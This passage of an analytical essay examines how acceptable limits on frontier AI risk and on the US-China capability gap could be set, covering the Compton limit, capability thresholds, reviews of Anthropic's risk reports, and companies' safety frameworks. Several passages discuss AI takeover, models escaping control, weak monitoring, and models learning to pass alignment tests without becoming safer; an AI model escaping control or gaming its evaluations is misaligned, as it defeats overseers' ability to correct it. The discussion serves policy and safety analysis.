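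That is far below anything in Jones's table for the benefits Jones assumes. Starr's factor is only a rough rule, and many people drive because they have no other way to get to work. People's behaviour also reflects what they tolerate when a danger is familiar and kills a few at a time, so it is weak evidence about what risk of extinction they would accept.

### The three-in-a-million limit

Writers on AI risk often mention a limit from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck discussed this with Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the early research, and reported in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million,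 and that the calculations put it slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

There is little other evidence that anyone set this limit. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that the project could go ahead only with "a firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, but he attached no number to this condition. In 1976, 14 years after Compton's death, Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected the story, saying that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

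The technical report on the question, completed by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in 1946, supports Bethe's account and contains no estimate of three in a million. The physicists calculated that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the fire would go out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Most likely, the scientists wanted to show that ignition was impossible, and the number came later, from Compton's memory or Buck's notes. In 2025 the *Guardian* gave Compton's odds as one in three million, a ninth of the earlier figure.

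Even a real limit that low would have been very hard to apply, because a calculation can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument puts the risk at one in a million if it is sound, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 100 times the argument's own estimate. Physicists from the same weapons programme made an error of this kind in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

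MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three students proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build highly advanced AI ends in loss of control. Companies that did so would still need a limit to compare their estimate with.

### Why companies limit capabilities instead

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A company whose model reaches the threshold must add safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues explain that capabilities are easier to assess than risk. A company can test what its model can do, but to estimate the risk it would also have to know how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society would defend itself. There are few past accidents to learn from, and no one group has all the relevant knowledge, since companies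 understand their models while governments hold the intelligence on terrorists.

The substitution leaves out most of what determines the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to use a model to build a weapon, the safeguards fail to stop 1 in 100 of them, and a group that gets help succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 1% a year. If the company loosens its safeguards so that 1 group in 10 gets through, the chance rises to almost 10%, even though the model is no more capable than before.

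A company with a risk limit could work backwards from it to the safeguards it needs. To keep the annual risk in this example below 0.1%, its safeguards would have to stop all but 1 group in 1,000. If a new model raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, they would have to stop all but 1 in 2,000. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly in this way. The company sets the limit, maps the routes from a capability to the harm, and then chooses capability thresholds and safeguards that should keep the risk within the limit. Everyday decisions still depend on capability tests, but outsiders can ask what level of risk the thresholds are meant to achieve.

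Without a risk limit, a company may also be strict about one danger and lax about another without noticing, since scores on a biology test and a hacking test have no common unit. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause mass harm rather than how likely it was to do so, which can make a threshold needlessly strict.

They acknowledge that a risk limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having different people assess different steps in the chain of events, so that each has less control over the total estimate. One person might estimate how likely a group is to acquire a pathogen, and another how likely the group is to release it. They still think risk limits should inform decisions but not determine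 them until estimates become more reliable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) examines unresolved problems in several steps of risk management, including setting criteria for acceptable risk and judging risks against them. In established risk management, an organization sets these criteria at the planning stage, before it identifies and analyses particular dangers. Existing AI standards are of limited help because they were mostly written for narrower systems, and the safety practices that companies have developed since often conflict with established methods. Most organizations do not even list systematically how people could misuse their systems, which is the starting point for the kind of calculation above.

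Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts disagree from problems with known solutions that organizations have not applied. Estimating the probability of losing control of AI is a problem of the first kind. A maximum acceptable probability can still be published before experts agree, because a limit can be set before anyone can measure the risk.

Capability thresholds have also become harder to apply. Anthropic's reports cover the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up beyond anyone's control. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of this risk as "very low". Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research for the next report. By then, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models scored too well on Anthropic's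 best task-based tests for the results to reveal much.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. They also show that knowing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is not enough to tell how dangerous it is.

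### Can anyone show that a limit is met?

Experience alone cannot show soon enough to be useful that the risk of catastrophe is below a given limit. If n independent years pass without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1% a year would therefore take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and supporting 0.1% would take about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI systems change every few months.

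Companies therefore have to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) through a series of claims expressed in words. For example, it says that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

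A reader with a numerical limit cannot tell from these words whether the risk is below it. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. The chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards fail to contain it is then 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. Another reader, who takes the phrases to mean 10% and 60%, gets 10% × 40%, or 4%. Both accept every claim, but the first would conclude that Anthropic meets a 1% limit and the second that the risk is four times that limit.

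In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

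An assurance that depends on a model's limited capabilities doesn't apply to a more capable model. If Anthropic had shown that its training reliably produced well-behaved models, some of that confidence might have carried over to the next one. Without that evidence, each new model needs a new argument, and the easiest part to make, that the model's capabilities are limited, gets weaker every time.

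The review was also modest in scope, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But a regulator checking a legal limit would want to inspect the evidence directly.

More access would not remove the underlying difficulty, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* as a lack of settled methods. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims when companies do not make claims that anyone could clearly verify or refute.

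In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would improve estimates of how much a given disaster would cost, but its probability would remain a matter of judgement.

A government that adopts a limit before anyone can measure the risk must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that credible estimates of a project's annual risk run from 0.2% to 5%. One government has a limit of 1% and lets companies proceed unless someone shows that they exceed it. Another has a limit of 4% but requires companies to show that they are below it, much as British nuclear operators must make a safety case before they run a reactor. The range of estimates is too wide to show either,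 so the government with the stricter limit allows the project and the other stops it.

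## Choosing a tolerable gap in AI capability

In the worked example, requiring a four-month lead was enough to change the recommended policy from pacing to racing. A real government that adopted such a requirement would first have to decide how to measure its lead. In mid-2026, the United States led China by between one and eleven months, depending on the measure.

### Measuring the gap

Analysts most often measure the gap in time. They take China's best model, find when an American model first performed as well, and count the months in between. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

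The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then, on mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, programming and hacking. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, it matched American models that were only two months old.

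CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because the centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some private ones that developers could not train for. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, beat DeepSeek's model by 78% to 44% on a private programming test, but only by 99% to 96% on high-school mathematics problems that were easy for both models. Averaging over many easy tests will therefore make almost any gap look small.

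Two stronger Chinese models followed that summer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from December overall and one from February on hacking. In July, the company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead was gone. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), after measuring Kimi K3's lag on two indexes.

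| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind | Does the US have a four-month lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | 2 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, overall | 6 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests, hacking only | 4 | Barely |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 | Yes |

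The figures for GLM-5.2 come from comparing release dates. An official who wanted to show that the United States had fallen below a four-month floor could have done so in either April or July by picking the right index. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because the Artificial Analysis index does not account for how hard each test is, and more than half of it consists of agent tasks and short programming problems. But Epoch AI had not finished testing Kimi K3, so the score behind the longer estimate is preliminary. Other commentators' guesses were similar, with thezvi putting the gap at about six months in *On Kimi K3* and Interconnects putting it at three to five.

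A general index can also hide a large gap in the one ability that matters. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, compares Kimi K3's hacking with that of the best American models. On 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models managed it on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a large American lead in hacking does not protect a small company with weak defences.

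Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March and described the gap as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% in October. These percentages are not very informative because they depend on where the scale starts. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 37%. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every score, these chances would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 4%.

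A floor set in months also stops matching a floor set in points when progress speeds up, because each month then covers more points. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead equals about 5 points, but at double the rate it would equal more than 9. This may already be happening. Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were 8 points behind the best closed models in early 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured only four. Writing about Kimi K3's smaller lag, thezvi also said that each month now represents more progress.

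The American lead looks far larger in computing power than in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay close despite this because they smuggle American chips, rent them in data centres abroad, and train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If that is right, the lead in chips indicates how large the lead in models could become rather than its current size.

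A lead in models doesn't guarantee a lead in deployment. Anthropic treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate parts of the competition, and thinks China could offset slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many months of model lead faster adoption would offset.

Each lag in the table measures how long ago an American model first did what a Chinese model can do now. A government that wants time to prepare for a new capability needs to estimate how long its rival will take to match its best model. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. On current trends, a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, after eleven months, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen. Using the same index, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months. The eleven-month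 figure is a forecast, and one unexpectedly good Chinese model could halve it.

### From a minimum lead to the largest possible lead

American policy once had something like a performance floor for its technological lead. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said export controls on key technologies had followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips, in which the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

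A new generation of chips arrives roughly every two years, so a couple of generations meant a lead of about four years. Officials could check whether they had that lead and, if so, give more weight to other goals, such as export income. The new aim has no such stopping point, because someone can always propose a policy that might make the lead larger. In theory, the policy that produced the largest possible lead would satisfy the aim, but under deep uncertainty nobody can identify that policy. If officials instead demand the best result they expect from any policy, every policy has an info-gap robustness of zero.

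The aim also puts no limit on what the government may give up for another month of lead. If the government has a firm limit on the risk of catastrophe, it can look for the largest lead among the policies that meet that limit. Without one, a government pursuing this aim should accept any increase in risk that makes the lead longer. In Gan's comparison of ten policies, the policy with the longest catch-up time carried far more risk than the safest policy that kept the leader ahead.

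Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions set technical limits that did not rise as American chips improved, so the gap would grow every year as long as China could not make better chips itself.

Later decisions have been closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip, which was a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. This again allows sales of older chips while holding back the newest, although the gap is smaller than under the earlier approach.

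The US government's stated aim remains ambitious and vague. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House subtitled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's leading models. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes the centre as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Dominance could be a satisficing threshold, since a country that had it could stop trying to extend its lead. The government now measures the gap in months, but none of these documents specifies how many months it needs.

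### A lead for military security

Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, and describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. When American companies release a model with major new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their software and set the rules for AI.

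In the other scenario, the government has not acted, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the world. Its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

Anthropic's main evidence is Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. This is a good argument against being behind, even briefly, but it does not show that a lead must be 12 months long.

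Anthropic offers no calculation to show that 12 months would be enough, or that six would not. It seems to have based the figure on what it thinks the United States could achieve with the right policies, much as Simon's house sellers set their acceptable price. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants the government to restrict, which is a reason to ask for the calculation, though it does not make the argument wrong.

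In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much, and for how long. He also asks whether the advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next model release. He was answering a later essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the questions apply just as well to the 2028 scenarios. Bauschard points out that a better model does not produce drones by itself, because a country also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units.

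Anthropic considers model quality the most important capability, because it expects better models to bring military power and customers. But in Anthropic's own bad scenario, China gains the advantage by deploying its models faster, even though American models are still slightly ahead. A minimum lead in model quality would rule out that scenario only if it were large enough to outweigh the difference in deployment, and Anthropic does not estimate how large that is.

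Bauschard's questions suggest a way to work out the minimum lead a country needs. Suppose a new American model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations, and operators need nine months to fix them. The government then needs a lead in hacking that will take rivals at least nine months to close, while a lead in mathematics is irrelevant. If operators could use AI to fix the flaws in three months, a three-month lead would be enough. The required lead depends on how quickly the country can defend itself, so the government could invest in faster repairs instead of a longer lead.

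Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough capability to deter attacks and defend themselves. That is a satisficing aim, unlike "as large of a lead as possible", although Bauschard does not quantify it either.

### A lead as time for safety

A country or company that is ahead can also slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. Anthropic argues that a close race would make this harder, because companies would feel pressure to release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is well ahead sometimes pauses while the laggard keeps racing, which partly supports this argument.

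The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that if Anthropic were three months ahead and used that time to build powerful AI more carefully, the chance of an AI takeover would still be high, perhaps around 20%. Greenblatt thinks a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, would substantially lower the risk, but does not expect anyone to have one.

A three-month lead would achieve so little, in this view, because existing safety methods probably won't work on AI that is far more capable than people, and AI could reach that level very quickly once it does most of the research itself. Having more computing power than its rival helps the leader somewhat, because it could use only as much as the rival does to make AI more capable and use the rest for safety. But Greenblatt warns that progress at the most dangerous stage could be so fast that even cutting the computing power for it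 by a factor of five to ten would gain little time. AI companies' security is also too weak to stop the most capable attackers, so a rival could end the lead at once by stealing the model.

Greenblatt's figures are one researcher's guesses and don't quantify "substantially lower", but they show how a limit on the risk of catastrophe can determine the lead a country needs. Suppose that the risk is 20% with a three-month lead and, as an invented assumption, that it halves with every additional six months. A government that accepts at most a 5% risk would need a 15-month lead, and one that accepts at most 1% would need about 29 months. The lead of about five months in the table would be too short for both.

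A lead that a country uses for safety is no longer available for military security. Bauschard describes Amodei as holding that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and that using all of it would leave them level with China. A government that wants to stay four months ahead can use only the part of its lead beyond four months, which is one month if it is five months ahead and 20 if it is 24 months ahead. Wanting a lead for both safety and military security therefore requires a larger minimum lead than either reason alone, which may be why people who care about both, as Anthropic does, ask for such a large one.

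How long a lead lasts during a slowdown also depends on where the rival's progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival gets half its speed from American chips and models and would catch up in ten months if the leader paused. If the leader also cut off that help, the rival would need 20 months. Two countries with the same measured lead could therefore have very different amounts of time to spend on safety.

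### Parity as stability

Others worry that a large lead would itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Neither side would have this reason to attack if the gap were small.

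The United States once accepted a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In January 1969 President Nixon, who had campaigned on restoring superiority over the Soviet Union, said that "sufficiency" was a better term for the goal. Nixon moved from a maximizing aim to a satisficing one, the reverse of Sullivan's change. The move made sense because each side could survive a first strike and still destroy the other, so extra missiles changed little.

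Nobody has identified an amount of AI capability beyond which more makes little difference. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow into a large one, and countries that are almost level would have the strongest reason to rush. Anthropic expects something like this, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods sooner.

Both sides of this argument could be right, since a very small gap could lead to careless racing and a very large one could lead to an attack. The safest gap would then be somewhere in between, if there is a range that both countries can accept.

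### When the rival has a limit too

Let L be the American lead in months, which is negative if China is ahead. Suppose the United States requires L to be at least a, and China will tolerate an L of at most b. An outcome can satisfy both countries only if a ≤ b.

In a hypothetical case where the United States requires a lead of at least four months and China tolerates at most two, no outcome satisfies both. A three-month compromise would be worse in one respect than either side's preferred outcome, because it would satisfy neither side. The lead would be too small for the United States and too large for China. If neither side accepts being behind at all, then a and b are both zero, and only exact parity satisfies both. Parity is not robust, because the slightest change puts one side behind.

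Two sides with compatible limits can still believe they are in conflict. Suppose the United States requires a lead of at least two months and China tolerates a lead of up to four, so that three months would satisfy both. In July 2026, American officials using the Artificial Analysis index would have seen a lead of about a month and a half and concluded it was too small. Chinese officials using Epoch AI's index would have seen a lead of about five months and concluded it was too large. To be satisfied on both indexes, the two countries would have to accept any lead between 1.2 and 5.3 months, a range about twice as wide as the two to four months they accept now.

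The limits need not conflict if the two sides care about different things. The United States might insist on a lead in hacking while China cares more about robots in its factories. But both are likely to care about abilities that matter for war.

Taken literally, the two governments' stated aims are incompatible. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and the United States wants dominance. A US aim of "as large of a lead as possible" conflicts with any limit China might set on that lead, unless the largest lead the United States can achieve is below the limit. But neither government has published the size of the gap it would refuse to accept, and their real limits may be looser than their stated aims suggest.

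### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that countries would use force to uphold such limits. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive advantage in AI would try to stop it. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of the rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since the major powers can all do this to each other, none of them can expect to get far ahead unopposed, and the threat should discourage them from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

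If they are right, a government cannot choose the size of its lead by itself. In the worked example, the analysts expected racing to produce a nine-month lead. If the rival would sabotage any lead above six months, racing would probably not produce that lead, and would also carry a risk of war that the analysts left out of their estimated probability of catastrophe.

The main criticism, which Jason Ross Arnold raised in 2025, is that a country may not be able to tell when to act against a rival. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate. In AI competition, it has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of the rival's progress. Estimates for models that anyone can test already differ by several months, and the most advanced models are secret at first. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview about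 six weeks before its limited release. A better training method might not be visible from outside a data centre. A country could therefore strike too late, or start a conflict over a breakthrough that never happened.

Even a well-timed attack might only delay a company, since it can keep copies of its model elsewhere and rent other computers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. Those measures would reduce the danger of a mistake, but for a threat to punish an intolerable lead to work, the other side must also know roughly what lead is intolerable.

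Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect. In its good scenario, the American advantage in 2028 is so great that it deters aggression. The two predictions may apply to different times. A rival might see no point in attacking once a lead is secure, but it has the strongest reason to attack while the lead is still growing and sabotage could stop it. The United States would have to get through that period to extend its lead from about five months to 12 or 24, and Anthropic's good scenario does not describe how the country would do this.

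## Who sets the limits in practice

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published the capability gap it would refuse to accept. Limits on the danger from AI are easier to find, but AI companies wrote most of them for their own models. Governments have mainly asked the companies to publish these limits and keep to them.

### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework for advanced AI in 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they focus on different harms and give the final decision to different people.

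| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, with no fixed number of deaths |
| Example of a threshold | A model that could replace all the company's researchers for at most five times the cost | A model that could help people with basic training make a known biological weapon | A model that could help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties |
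| Who decides | Management, though the board and an outside trust must approve some risk reports | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Councils inside the company |

None of these thresholds is a probability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, a company whose model could help people make chemical or biological weapons should have a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the risk was 1% to begin with, one reader might call a rise to 1.2% significant, while another might only call it significant at 2%.

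Anthropic would treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if AI progressed as much in one year as it previously had in two, and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. For example, if effective computing power, which combines more chips with better methods, had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in one year.

Anthropic says that for most dangers it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The company therefore sets the limit, chooses the test and judges the result itself. It expects developers to disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

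### When a rival releases a riskier model

A company can keep its capability thresholds and still weaken the safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed this if the company confirmed that a rival had developed or released a model that crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of danger, as long as the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they were stronger.

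The clause replaces a limit on total risk with a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. In the invented example from the discussion of capability thresholds, 20 groups a year tried to use a model to build a weapon. Safeguards failed to stop 1 in 100 of them, and a group that got help succeeded 5% of the time, so the annual risk was about 1%. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 20 groups can use it, and the annual risk rises to 64%. If the first company then removed its own safeguards, the risk would still be 64%, so the removal would add no marginal risk to a baseline that includes the rival's model.

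OpenAI's clause would not let it go quite that far, because its safeguards had to remain stronger than the rival's. But when the rival has none, safeguards that stop one group in twenty would be enough. This condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it makes the minimum for both depend on the least careful developer in the industry.

The calculation also depends heavily on how good the rival's model is. If groups using it succeeded only 3% of the time, the annual risk would be about 46% with the first company's safeguards and 64% without them. Under OpenAI's framework, the company that compares the two models is the one that would benefit from looser safeguards. Williams and Freund see the same problem in a former Anthropic exception, which they say would have encouraged the company to call an increase in risk small even when it wasn't.

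The argument for marginal risk is strongest when people who want to misuse AI can switch models, because a strict company then loses customers without making anyone much safer. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's recklessness doesn't justify a company taking the same risk with its own model, because a second dangerous model adds to the danger of the first. If two companies' models each had an independent 4% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 7.8%.

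Google DeepMind's framework had a looser condition. Its February 2025 version recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The policy allowed an exception because of competitors only in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

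The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to press the American government to act.

In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

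Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point changed too. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards for future models, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model used to be a commitment and is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

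The old policy set a performance floor by requiring Anthropic to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. A company can pass this cost-benefit test even when the risk is very high, if it believes the world would be even worse off without it. Anthropic could therefore report that the industry's risk was unacceptably high and still continue developing models.

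Some people inside and outside management can object. If Anthropic uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Since April, Anthropic has also let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the policy change at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise that a company won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting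 it could require expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are good reasons to doubt how much protection the old promise gave. But a company that publicly promises to stop under certain conditions at least gives outsiders something to hold it to, and the risk reports do not replace that.

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei saying the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by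 January".

Amodei did not say what would satisfy the company. Anthropic is acting as a satisficer with an undisclosed minimum, so outsiders cannot tell in January whether it has met that minimum or lowered it. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors did not seem to mind them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

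### Laws that leave the limit to the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer defines tiers of risk, explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and allows a margin for error. If a model does not meet these criteria, the developer must reduce the risk before releasing it.

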